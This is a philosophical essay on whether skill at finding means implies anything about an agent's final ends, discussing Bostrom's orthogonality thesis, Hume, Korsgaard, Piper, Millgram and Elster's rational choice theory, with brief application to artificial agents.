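# Whether instrumental rationality separates an agent's capability from the ends it pursues

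## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether acting rationally involves anything more. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up a version of this dispute because they want to know whether a machine that is very good at achieving its ends would also have sensible ends.

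A planner who schedules vaccine deliveries for a rural district knows which roads flood in March, how long each cool box keeps a dose usable and which clinics close on Wednesdays. She could use this knowledge to get nearly every dose to a patient in time, or to spoil most of them by sending the van down a flooded road, with the oldest cool box, to a closed clinic. Her knowledge and her ability to plan are the same in both cases, and only her goal differs. The same is true of a program that ranks schedules by the number of usable doses delivered. Someone could reverse the ranking without changing the rest of the code.

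The example shows only that the same skills can serve two opposed ends. It leaves open whether any end could go with any amount of skill. It also doesn't settle whether a planner who aims at spoiled doses is making a mistake in reasoning, as opposed to being a bad person, or whether she would stop if she came to think she was making such a mistake.

### Capability, ends and means

Capability is how well an agent predicts, plans and brings about outcomes, where an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of something. Writers on AI often call this "intelligence", and Bostrom (2012) uses the word in roughly this narrow sense in *The Superintelligent Will*. The everyday sense is broader and includes good judgement about what is worth doing. If we define intelligence to include that judgement, intelligent agents have good ends by definition, but we learn nothing about what a skilful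 planner might do.

A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something it pursues only because it serves another end. Writers on AI call these "final goals" and "subgoals". A rough test is whether the agent would still pursue the thing if it stopped being useful. The planner wants the freezer at the northern depot repaired, but she would lose interest in it if the depot closed, so the repair is an instrumental end. A final end need not be noble or permanent. One person's final end can also be another's instrumental end. Money, for example, is an instrumental end for most people but perhaps a final end for a miser.

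Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental ends, or subgoals, as it learns more. A planner who gives up on the northern depot after a flood still wants the same things for their own sake. So when capable agents change their plans, that is no evidence that they would change their final ends.

An agent has an end only if that end steers what it does, so a sentence in the planner's job description is not automatically her end. Bostrom similarly suggests that a set of motivations may have to be functionally integrated with a machine's decision processes before the machine counts as having them.

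The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that may help to bring an end about, including things that make up part of the end, satisfy a precondition for it or keep an obstacle away. If the end is vaccinating a village, driving the van to the clinic helps to cause it, giving the first injection is part of it, getting the import permit satisfies a precondition, and servicing the refrigerator prevents a failure. A means doesn't have to guarantee success and needs only some chance of helping.

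Instrumental rationality, the choosing of suitable means, is close to capability, and Bostrom treats the two as nearly the same thing. They can come apart, though. Philosophers mostly discuss instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence among a person's attitudes. On that understanding an agent fails when three things hold together:

- it intends an end E;
- it believes that it will achieve E only if it intends some means M;
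- it does not intend M.

The planner is incoherent in this way if she intends to supply the hill clinic by Friday, believes that she will manage it only if she decides to hire a four-wheel-drive, and does not decide to hire one. She can become coherent by deciding to hire the vehicle, but also by giving up her intention to supply the clinic, so coherence alone does not favour keeping an end over dropping it.

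Coherence differs from capability partly in that it does not require true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. Her intention fits her end and her belief, but she is about to mix petrol with tonic. An agent that often made such mistakes would have little capability, however coherent it was.

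An agent might also predict very well and get nothing done. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard imagines a being that can work out what causes what, and so can identify the means to its ends, but this knowledge does not move it to act. Capability in the full sense requires both predicting well and acting on the predictions.

### Three questions

With these terms the questions left over from the vaccine example can be put more exactly.

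1. The conceptual question: does skill at finding means imply anything about an agent's final ends?
2. The normative question: can a final end be irrational?
3. The motivational question: would an agent that judged its final end irrational change it?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis answers the conceptual question by claiming that almost any level of capability could, in principle, be combined with almost any final end. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes of a graph along which a point can move independently.) The thesis is about which kinds of agents are possible, not how likely people are to build each kind.

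The normative question needs narrowing, because hardly anyone disputes certain ways of criticising an end. An end may rest on a false belief, as when someone sets out to please a person who does not exist, or it may conflict with other things the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker whose strongest desire is for health but who intends, out of habit, to have a smoke. Lighting up is coherent with that intention, but he is incoherent overall. Someone who thinks people's ultimate desires are not subject to reason can still say that he is going wrong by his own standards.

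The harder case is a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, who knows which button will do it, and who intends to press it. His beliefs, desires and intentions are all consistent with one another. On a desire-based theory, what a person ought to do depends on that person's own strongest intrinsic desires, so he ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, it depends on what is valuable whether or not anyone wants it, so he presumably ought not to. The normative question is whether there can be something wrong, as a matter of reason, with a final end like his, which rests on no factual error and is consistent with everything else the agent wants.

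The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* asks whether the norms that bind people when they deliberate give them resources to reflect critically on their ends, or are exclusively instrumental. Instrumentalism is the view that practical rationality consists only of instrumental rationality, so an instrumentalist would say the norms are exclusively instrumental.

Even if the instrumentalist is mistaken and some final ends are irrational, a clever agent might still have such an end and keep it. Consider a retired man who keeps a daily tally of the number plates that pass his window. He has no use for the tally, no longer enjoys it, and misses dinners for it. When his daughter tells him that it is unreasonable to care about this, he thinks it over and agrees. Suppose he is right. The next morning he is back at the window. He is also very good at keeping the tally, having moved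 his chair for a better view and studied the bus timetable so that he can eat while traffic is thin.

The answer to the normative question is yes here by stipulation, but the other two questions are still open. The pensioner's agreement has not made him give up the end, and the end's irrationality has not made him any less skilled at pursuing it. One pensioner does not prove that a vastly more capable agent could be like this, but anyone who says it could not needs to give a further reason.

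One such reason comes from Plato's Socrates, who denied that people ever act freely and intentionally against their own judgement of what is best, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts. Philosophers call such action weakness of will. If Socrates was right, the man at the window has not really concluded that he should stop. Few people who have tried to give up a habit will find this convincing. Even if it were true, it would be an extra premise about how judgement governs action, added to the claim that some ends are irrational. It would also concern actions, while the motivational question concerns ends. The man might stay away from the window for a week out of embarrassment and still want the tally as much as ever, or he might try to stop wanting it and fail.

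Korsgaard (1996), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, poses a more serious challenge to separating the normative and motivational questions. She distinguishes doubt about whether reason can give substantive guidance on what to do from doubt about how far reason can serve as a motive, and argues that the doubt about motive has no force of its own. If there are reasons that do not depend on a person's desires, then a rational person can act on them, and someone who is unmoved has failed to be rational on that occasion. Paul Russell disagrees in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. He traces the distinction to David Hume, who wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and objects that Korsgaard never explains how reason by itself gets a body to move. Saying that rational agents respond to reasons states what it takes to count as rational,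 but Russell wants an explanation of what moves them to act.

We don't need to settle their disagreement here, because Korsgaard's account leaves open whether reasons will motivate any particular agent. She holds that reasons motivate people insofar as they are rational, and that rage, grief or illness can interfere with their rationality. So even if she is right and Russell is wrong, we can't predict that an agent will drop an end it has judged irrational unless we also know that it is disposed to listen to reason. Most humans may have that disposition to some degree, but whether every capable agent must have it is part of what is in dispute.

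Independence holds in the other directions as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom discusses, imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be impeccable at prediction and planning. So someone can hold both that certain ends are irrational and that skill at finding means does not rule them out.

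Conversely, some ends might fit badly with high capability without being irrational. For example, Bostrom notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. And even if no end is ever irrational, an agent could give one up because bad philosophy had convinced it that the end was irrational.

These distinctions matter most for anyone who hopes that reason will lead capable agents to good ends. That hope depends on several claims. Bad ends must be irrational, which requires more than a yes to the normative question, since the planner who spoils vaccines might be wicked without being irrational. A sufficiently capable agent must be able to discover that its end is irrational. It must then change that end, and the new end must be better. Doubt about any one of these claims is enough to doubt that capability guarantees good ends. Capability and good ends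 could also be connected without reason, because the process that produces capable agents, such as evolution or the training of an AI system, might tend to give them certain ends. The orthogonality thesis does not exclude this empirical possibility.

### Where the main authors stand

Hume held that people find means by reasoning and get their ends from their passions, so a final end cannot in itself be contrary to reason. Jon Elster treats rational choice theory as advice on how best to achieve one's aims, whatever they are. Immanuel Kant accepted that reason directs people to the means to their ends but thought that it also imposes requirements that hold whatever they want. Nicholas Rescher (1988) defines rationality as the intelligent pursuit of appropriate objectives, so skill in pursuing an inappropriate one falls short of rationality. Bostrom holds that capability and final ends can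 vary almost independently, and he leaves open whether some of those ends are irrational.

Hume and Rescher contradict each other, but Rescher and Bostrom need not, even though they can seem opposed. A machine that used enormous ingenuity to count the grains of sand on a beach could be irrational in Rescher's sense and still be superintelligent in Bostrom's.

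## Hume's view that reason finds means and the passions set ends

The best-known case for separating reason from ends is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume complains that philosophers and ordinary people talk of a combat between reason and passion, and think people virtuous only so far as they follow reason. He sets out to prove, against this view, that reason alone can never move anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He uses "passion" for all desires, aversions and emotions, including mild ones.

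*Hume on Rational Final Ends* (Piper, 1988) names Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston as the moralists Hume wanted to refute. Clarke held that right actions fit their circumstances much as geometrical quantities stand in proportion to one another, and Wollaston held that immoral actions are self-contradictory. Both thought that a person could discover these truths by reasoning alone, and that recognising them was enough to oblige the person to act accordingly.

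### Why reasoning alone moves nobody

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning concerns relations among ideas, as in arithmetic. Probable reasoning concerns matters of fact that we learn from experience, especially causes and effects. If these are the only kinds, and neither can move anyone to act by itself, then reason alone cannot motivate action.

Hume argues that demonstrative reasoning affects what we do only by improving our judgement about causes and effects, which are the subject of probable reasoning. His example is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.

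In Hume's account, probable reasoning can change what a person does, but the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure from some object. That prospect makes the person averse to the object or drawn to it, and the feeling then spreads to the object's causes and effects, which reasoning identifies. This is why people often change their plans when they learn new facts. Suppose a woman learns that a certain lichen dyes wool purple, but she cares about neither lichen nor purple wool. She now knows a means to something she doesn't want, so she has no motive to gather the lichen.

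Hume argues that reason cannot hold back a passion because it cannot produce an action by itself. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and any such impulse could also produce an action by itself. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume explains apparent conflicts between reason and desire as conflicts between passions. A student who gets up at five to revise, while longing to stay in bed, feels that her reason has overcome her desire, which seems to contradict Hume's view. On his account, one passion has overcome another. People mistake calm passions for reasoning because they hardly feel them. Hume's examples include benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good. He takes strength of mind to be the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. The student can't check this explanation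 by looking inward, since a calm desire and reasoning would feel much the same to her if Hume is right. So the calm passions let him explain her experience, but they don't add to his argument that reasoning alone can't motivate action.

Hume's argument has a weak point in its first step, the premise that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, observes that anyone who believes in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in an intention or a desire, will reject this premise and say that practical reasoning is a third kind. Zimmerman (2007), in *Hume's Reasons*, defends Hume against the charge of begging the question. Zimmerman reads Hume as starting from the idea that reason's function is to represent things accurately, and arguing that a faculty with this function cannot produce action on its own. This gives the premise some support,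 although an opponent can still reply that accurate representation is only part of what reason does.

Hume also seems inconsistent. The abstract of a talk called *The Passions of David Hume* notes that he elsewhere allows mere ideas to motivate sometimes, and that he calls the passions blind without reason's direction. Piper tries to reconcile such passages by distinguishing a necessary condition from a contributing cause. If I want cherry pie and discover one on the table, I walk to the table. I would not have walked there without the discovery, but Piper says that the desire moved me, because the same discovery would have left me where I was if I had not wanted pie. This seems too strict about causes, since the desire would not have taken me to the table without the discovery either, and we ordinarily count both as causes. Hume needs only the weaker claim that no belief is enough to motivate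 action without a passion, and the pie example supports that.

### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume gives a separate argument based on what passions are. He calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high. For Hume, truth consists in ideas agreeing with the things they represent. A passion represents nothing, so it cannot disagree with anything, and therefore cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

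Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. In one, the passion rests on a false belief that something exists, as when a man lies awake fearing a burglar but has only heard the boiler. In the other, the person acts on the passion but chooses means that won't achieve the end, because he has misjudged cause and effect. Correcting the mistake usually changes the passion. Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but his longing stops when someone convinces him that it isn't. He adds that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

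If a passion involves neither mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. So someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not, in Hume's view, going against reason. If they were right about what would happen to the finger and to the world, they would have made no error that reasoning could find. Hume is not recommending this preference or denying that it would be monstrous. He says the same about choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, and about preferring what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good, so on his view reason supports prudence no more than it supports morality.

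Hume's claim that anger, like height, represents nothing is hard to accept. People are angry at someone and afraid of something, and Piper argues that we could not tell grief from fear without mentioning what each is about, since a knotted stomach and a racing heart go with both. If passions represent their objects, they might be open to error. But Piper thinks this barely limits which ends a person can have. It rules out only ends that nobody could conceive of attaining because they are self-contradictory, such as being fashionably thin while eating Black Forest torte on demand. The destruction of the world is possible, so it is not ruled out as an end.

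Millgram explains why Hume found the premise natural. Hume thought of mental contents as something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Every feature of a picture helps determine what it depicts except its brightness, or "vivacity", so Hume could distinguish believing something from imagining it only by saying that belief is the brighter picture. Desire can't be another degree of brightness, because more evidence can brighten a belief but won't turn it into a desire. Hume therefore had to treat desires as a different sort of thing, with no content at all. Philosophers gave up this theory of content long ago, and Millgram concludes that Hume's modern followers cannot simply borrow the arguments that depend on it.

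Humeans can try to replace Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. A planner's desire that every clinic have vaccine represents clinics with vaccine, but it doesn't represent them as already having it, so an empty refrigerator doesn't make the desire false. This supports the claim that desires are not true or false in the way beliefs are, but not the claim that reason cannot fault them. Someone might hold that to desire a thing is partly to take it to be good, and that one can be mistaken about what is good. A Humean has to argue against that view on other grounds.

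### The causal thesis and the evaluative thesis

Zimmerman separates two claims in Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. The causal thesis is that reason cannot cause action without the passions. The evaluative thesis is that it is improper to assess what people do as reasonable or unreasonable. Applied to ends, the evaluative thesis means that no final end is contrary to reason.

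The causal thesis does not entail the evaluative thesis, because a standard can apply to something without changing it. A surveyor can establish that a wall is four centimetres out of plumb, but measuring the wall does not straighten it. Similarly, reasoning might establish that an end is not worth having and leave the person pursuing it as keenly as before, like the pensioner with his number plates.

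To get from one thesis to the other, we would have to add that something is a requirement of reason on a person only if recognising it moves her. This is a substantial premise, akin to moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act right is moved to some degree to do it. Two of Samuel Clarke's critics, John Clarke and Francis Hutcheson, came close to accepting the premise, since by Piper's account both concluded that an action is obligatory only if the agent feels impelled to perform it. Korsgaard, as we saw, instead makes the doubt about motive depend on the doubt about guidance.

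Hume himself argues for the evaluative thesis more directly, from the claim that passions represent nothing. The objections to that argument therefore matter more than claims about motivation in deciding whether ends can be irrational.

Hutcheson also argued that if every end needed a prior reason to excite us to pursue it, we would want each thing for the sake of another in an infinite series and have no ultimate end. Hume similarly claimed in his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that ultimate ends appeal entirely to people's sentiments. The regress shows that justification by usefulness must stop somewhere, but it leaves open whether ends can be justified in another way. Someone can think friendship is worth having for its own sake without thinking that it serves a further end.

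### Whether Hume believed in a norm about means

Instrumentalism, now commonly called "Humean", can naturally be expressed as directives of the form "if you want E, do M", which Kant calls imperatives. Hume issues no such directive in this part of the *Treatise*. He describes what happens when people discover that their means are insufficient, which is that their passions yield without opposition. Someone whose passions did not yield would not fit this description, but they would not be disobeying a directive.

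Some scholars conclude that Hume recognised no norm of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jean Hampton, Millgram and Korsgaard among them, and cites Kieran Setiya for objections. Millgram argues that "reason is the slave of the passions" must mean whatever the arguments around it prove. If those arguments are valid, they prove that reasoning never produces practical conclusions, including conclusions about means.

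Millgram describes a man who wants a persimmon and works out that he can get one from the top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desire, yet he does not come to want to fetch it. On this reading of Hume, he has made no mistake. Most people's desires do respond to such information, but only because people happen to be built that way. Korsgaard imagines a being that can identify the means to its ends but is never moved by that knowledge. On this reading, nothing would be wrong with its reason either.

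Defenders of the usual reading note that Hume says reason "alone" does not move us, so perhaps he means that reasoning about means must start from a desire. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises. If desires were premises of practical reasoning, the need for them would not show that reason fails to move us. Millgram concludes that Hume must have thought beliefs and passions interact in some way that is not reasoning.

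Piper, by contrast, credits Hume with the thesis that acting rationally is using one's intellect to get what one wants efficiently. She cites passages where people learn the means to happiness through reason or use it to discover which causes lead to which effects. A sceptic can accept these passages, because they describe what reasoning contributes and leave open whether someone who ignores it is irrational. The sceptical reading seems to fit the *Treatise* better, mainly because Hume insists that when someone chooses bad means, the fault lies in the judgement rather than the passion. Hume may have changed his mind later. Millgram notes that Hume withdrew his claim about vivacity in an appendix to the *Treatise*, and that one argument in the *Enquiry* looks distinctly instrumentalist.

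Hume's position in the *Treatise* is a poor account of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Broome's case of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the open window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so Hume could not fault him, yet he is plainly irrational. The opposite case is a drinker who mistakes petrol for gin, because her belief is false but her intention fits it.

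A few philosophers deny that we are normatively required to will the necessary means to our ends. Stephen Finlay makes this argument in a volume reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Hume on Motivation and Virtue*), and he attributes the view to Hume. The reviewer doubts the attribution but takes the argument seriously.

Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, describes the theories now called Humean as descendants of Hume's own. Their distinguishing claim is that reasons for action rest ultimately on an agent's own contingent desires and similar states. Hume's arguments count against the norm that people ought to take the means to their ends as much as against any other practical norm, so anyone who holds both a Humean theory and that norm needs a different argument for the norm. Korsgaard's later paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* denies that a requirement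 about means could stand alone in any case.

### Calm passions and rational ends

Other readers have looked to the calm passions for a way Hume could call some final ends rational. He knew that desires are poor guides to what people will be glad of later. An immediate pleasure excites us more than a larger one next year, and we feel more warmly toward a statesman who serves our own country than toward an equally good one abroad. Hume says people correct for these biases by taking up a "steady and general" point of view.

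Piper reconstructs the correction from Hume's account of property. I notice that I own things and that my neighbour might take them. I then put myself in her position and see that she has the same worry about me. We share an interest in keeping our possessions, and this leads to a convention of leaving each other's goods alone. With repetition, following the convention becomes a habit, which a calm passion sustains.

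The argument for rational ends is that these workings of the passions are regular and universal, like laws of nature. Reason is the faculty that discovers such laws, so perhaps ends that arise according to them count as rational. Piper replies that a law relating two things does not make either of them rational. Acid turns litmus paper red by a law of nature, but that makes neither the acid nor the colour rational. The same applies to a craving for torte that grows as the torte gets nearer. Hume also says that what people call reason, when they speak of it opposing passion, is only a calm and general passion that takes a distant view.

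Piper seems right about the texts, though she regards the result as a defect in Hume's view. Her example is Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating land and money. She thinks a view that cannot call this set of ends irrational has missed something. A Humean could answer that we recoil from such a life because it is wretched and friendless, and that it may have frustrated calmer desires Hughes had. If he had no such desires, the Humean must say that our recoil reflects our own feelings and that there was no fault in his reasoning.

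Zimmerman reads Hume more generously. He thinks Hume's commitment to the evaluative thesis is very thin, and that in Hume's positive theory our evaluations come from reason working together with sympathy or humanity. On this reading, people have reasons to be prudent and moral that don't depend on what else they want. But because these evaluations depend partly on sympathy or humanity, it is unclear what reasons a creature with neither would have.

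### What follows for an artificial agent

An artificial agent might be such a creature. Suppose a system learns from medical records exactly how much pain various treatments cause. If the causal thesis holds for it, it can predict pain better, but the knowledge alone gives it no motive to prevent any. Something in the system would have to turn a prediction of someone's pain into a reason to act differently. In people, sympathy does this. On Millgram's account of Hume, when we infer what another person feels, the belief produces a similar feeling in us. Whether a machine has any counterpart to sympathy depends on how its designers built and trained it.

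A program may also lack the other motives Hume thought people shared. He attributed kindness to children and the love of life to instincts "originally implanted in our natures", but a program has no such instincts unless someone or something supplies them. His account of property assumes creatures with goods to lose and neighbours able to take them. An agent that owned nothing, or that nobody could rob, might fully understand the convention of respecting property and have no interest of its own in following it.

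On Hume's causal thesis, therefore, knowledge alone would not make a machine care about what people care about, though training might. Hume drew his psychology from human beings, so it cannot settle whether a trained network keeps anything like beliefs separate from anything like passions. Researchers would have to examine such networks to find out.

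## Elster's view that rational choice gives conditional advice about means

Hume described how people come to want the means to their ends, but he did not tell them to take those means. In *Rational choice* (2015), a chapter of his textbook on explanation in the social sciences, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster starts instead from principles about how people should behave to realise their aims, "whatever they might be". These principles are conditional imperatives of the form "if you want E, do M", which Kant called hypothetical. An example is "if you want the dough to rise, don't mix the yeast with boiling water". Someone making flatbread can ignore this advice without making a mistake.

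Elster treats rational choice theory as normative first and explanatory second. He thinks its principles can also explain what people do if people follow them, but he finds from observations that this assumption is partly unfounded. Suppose a shopper burns five pounds' worth of petrol to save two pounds on a kettle. Her trip is evidence against using the theory to predict what shoppers do, but not against its advice, which would have left her three pounds better off if money was what she cared about.

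Social scientists disagree about whether rational choice theory is normative first and explanatory second. In *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, Tiefensee discusses one camp that thinks the assumption of rationality describes the real causes of action, and another that treats it as a convenient fiction for making predictions. She argues that both are wrong because the assumption is a normative claim. Elster agrees that the normative role comes first, but he still wants to use the theory to explain behaviour.

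The advice applies whether or not the agent is selfish. In *Why Elster is stuck and needs to recover his faith*, Hollis (1991) points out that a rational agent's preferences can include love for friends and altruism towards people in need. Elster calls the confusion of rationality with egoism a crude error. He also doesn't require preferences to last. Someone who prefers A to B only because she is furious still acts rationally, in his sense, when she chooses A.

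### Action, desires, beliefs and information

Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), the first edition of the textbook, calls an action rational if it meets three conditions:

1. The action is the best way to satisfy the agent's desires, given its beliefs.
2. The beliefs are as well supported as they can be, given the agent's evidence.
3. The evidence results from an optimal investment in gathering information.

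A gardener who wants a large crop of tomatoes plants them out in May because she believes the frosts are over. She meets the first condition if planting then is the best thing to do given that belief. She fails the second if her thermometer showed frost last night and she chose to ignore it. She fails the third if she never looked at a free weather forecast, or if she paid a meteorologist more than the tomatoes were worth.

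The gardener's desires help determine what she should do and how much she should find out, but none of Elster's conditions determines what she should desire.

Elster also requires that an action result from the desires and beliefs that make it rational, so doing the right thing by fluke is not enough. A rational belief must also have the right causes. He reports that both smokers and non-smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that smokers also have a self-serving bias towards discounting them. If the two errors cancelled out in some smoker, that smoker would believe what an unbiased person believes, but the belief would still not be rational.

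Rationality in Elster's sense differs from capability, which concerns results. A walker who sees a dark shape on the path might leap back before thinking. The shape could be a snake and she has no time to check, so she has done what she would have chosen after careful calculation. Elster says her reaction mimics rationality without being rational. An agent that had only such reflexes might be very capable, as long as its surroundings suited them.

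### Expected utility

An agent can choose the best option only if their preferences make some option best. Elster therefore requires preferences to be transitive. If you think A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, you should think A is at least as good as C. A shopper could violate this by preferring one apple to another whenever it is better in two of three respects, say price, taste and how long it keeps. She might then prefer apple A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer could charge her a penny for each swap to an apple she prefers, and repeat the cycle until she had no pennies left.

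Preferences should also be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, but Elster does not regard incompleteness as a failing. For example, someone who wants to give her only ice cream to whichever of two children would enjoy it more may be unable to compare their enjoyment. These requirements concern the form of preferences, and philosophers dispute whether they also limit the content.

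If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous (roughly, without sudden jumps between nearly identical options), we can represent them with a utility function that assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. "Utility" here is shorthand for the agent's preferences and does not measure pleasure.

Numbers that only rank outcomes can't guide choices under risk. In Elster's example, option A leads with equal probability to outcomes numbered 3 and 4, and option B to outcomes numbered 1 and 5. A has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Squaring the numbers preserves their order but gives B the higher average, 13 against 12.5.

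John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by considering preferences among lotteries. They assigned the best outcome the number 1 and the worst the number 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent would be indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery with probability *p* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. If you are indifferent between a certain week in Lisbon and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of your ideal holiday and a 0.3 chance of your most dreaded one, the week in Lisbon has a utility of 0.7. The method also requires the independence axiom, which states that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when we combine both in the same way with a third.

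The expected utility of an action *a* is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $o_i$, and $u(o_i)$ is the utility of that outcome. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest total. The agent's beliefs enter the formula through the probabilities and its ends through the utilities, so an agent can improve its predictions without any change in what it values.

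Suppose two agents must each choose between two plans for a factory. Plan 1 yields 90 paperclips and 60 doses of medicine. Plan 2 yields 40 doses and either 200 paperclips or none, with equal probability. One agent values only paperclips and the other only doses, and each counts every extra unit as equally valuable.

| | Expected paperclips | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 90 | 60 |
| Plan 2, if the probability is 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
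| Plan 2, if the probability is 0.4 | 80 | 40 |

The paperclip agent chooses plan 2, because 100 is more than 90, and the dose agent chooses plan 1. Now suppose better prediction corrects the probability from 0.5 to 0.4. The paperclip agent switches to plan 1, because 90 is more than 80, but it still values only paperclips. Both agents now choose the same plan, so someone who saw only this choice could not tell which agent valued medicine.

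A choice of plan 1 at the original probability would not have settled the matter either. An agent might value paperclips but care less about each additional one, so its utility is the square root of the number it gets. Its expected utility would be about 9.5 from plan 1 and 7.1 from plan 2, and it would choose plan 1 out of caution.

The example also shows how Elster's third condition depends on ends. Suppose that, with the probability at 0.5, the agents could find out in advance whether plan 2 would produce its paperclips. The paperclip agent would choose plan 2 if it would and plan 1 if it would not, for an average of 145 paperclips. That is 45 more than it expects without the information, so it should be willing to give up as many as 45 to find out. The dose agent should give up nothing, because plan 1 is better for it either way. Two agents with the same ability to learn may therefore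 end up with quite different knowledge because they have different ends.

### The thin and the broad theory

Elster goes beyond advice about means in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which Mongin (1991) examines in detail in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*. On what Elster calls the thin theory, rationality is consistency. An agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another, as must its desires, and its actions must fit both, whatever the agent believes or desires.

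The thin theory is less demanding than the expected-utility formula. Elster denies that continuity is part of rationality, and Mongin thinks completeness isn't either. An agent can also have reasons for an action without judging it the best one available. In the economist Herbert Simon's models of "satisficing", for example, people choose an option that is good enough. A traveller who takes the first clean hotel room she finds is consistent, although she hasn't maximised anything.

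On the broad theory, the agent's beliefs and desires must themselves be rational. Elster places this theory between the thin one and a full theory of the true and the good. Rational beliefs need not be true, since a detective can follow good evidence to the wrong suspect. But they must be more than consistent, because a man who thinks all his neighbours are spies can fit every friendly greeting into his theory. Elster suggests, while admitting that this is more controversial, that rational desires also need more than consistency and less than moral goodness. He proposes that they must be autonomous, which depends on how the agent came to have them.

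The three conditions in Elster's textbook go beyond the thin theory by requiring good evidence for beliefs, but they require nothing similar for desires. Hollis says Elster always takes "rational" to mean instrumentally rational. This fits the later books Hollis was reviewing, in which Elster treats social norms as a source of irrational motives because people usually follow them without regard to consequences. Hollis's description does not fit the broad theory in *Sour Grapes*, under which someone might choose excellent means to satisfy a desire and still fall short of rationality because of where the desire came from.

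### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. If he believes it, he has made a factual error, which Hume could already criticise. If he instead knows that the grapes are sweet but stops wanting them, he has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to what is available.

It isn't obvious what is wrong with the fox ceasing to want grapes it can't reach. Richard Holton observes in his preface to *Sour Grapes* (2016) that if satisfying desires were all that mattered, changing a desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately fit their desires to the world, and Holton regards their planning of their own characters as perfectly rational. "But the fox is no Buddhist", he adds. A blind causal mechanism changed the fox's desires, and the fox had no say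 in it.

Adaptation can affect what people do as well as how content they are. Suppose a woman would most like to be a surgeon, then a nurse, then a ward clerk, and learns that no medical school will take her. If she comes to prefer nursing to surgery, she becomes a nurse, as she would have done anyway. But she might overadapt, persuade herself that a clerk's job is better than a nurse's, and become a clerk. Elster thinks people in many status societies tend to overadapt.

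Elster suggests that overshooting is a sign of blind adaptation and doesn't occur when people plan their desires deliberately. Another sign is that blind adaptation typically makes people think less of what they can't have, while planners tend to think more of what they can have. Mongin objects that nobody has tested the claim about overshooting, and that cases involving both processes would make it hard to test. For example, a soldier who asks to be sent to the front may be hoping that battle will make him braver. If he becomes recklessly indifferent to danger, we can't tell whether his planning or the blind mechanism caused the overshooting.

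Mongin also notes that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, which makes it hard to express the difference between downgrading one option and upgrading the others. If the fox values the grapes ten points less, he makes the same choices as he would if he valued everything else ten points more.

Mongin also objects that Elster does not define autonomy rigorously. Elster offers several formal criteria. By one, we may presume that people's desires are autonomous if what they would like best is out of their reach, since someone who had fully adapted would not want anything unavailable. By another, which he proposes tentatively, people should not reverse their strict preference between two options just because the set of available options has changed.

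These criteria conflict in one of Elster's main examples, the Industrial Revolution. People who lived through it could imagine a fairer industrial society and wanted it, which suggests autonomy. But the comparison made their own society look worse to them, and in Elster's example they reverse their preference between that society and preindustrial life, which his tentative criterion forbids. Mongin is also puzzled that Elster assumes preindustrial villagers could have ranked a kind of society that did not yet exist.

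Mongin sees this as a typical difficulty with Elster's method. Elster relies on the thin theory for as long as possible, and when it is not enough, it's not always clear what he is adding. This criticism seems right about autonomy. We can recognise that something odd has happened to the fox without having a definition, but we can't work out how to classify less familiar cases from the fox's alone.

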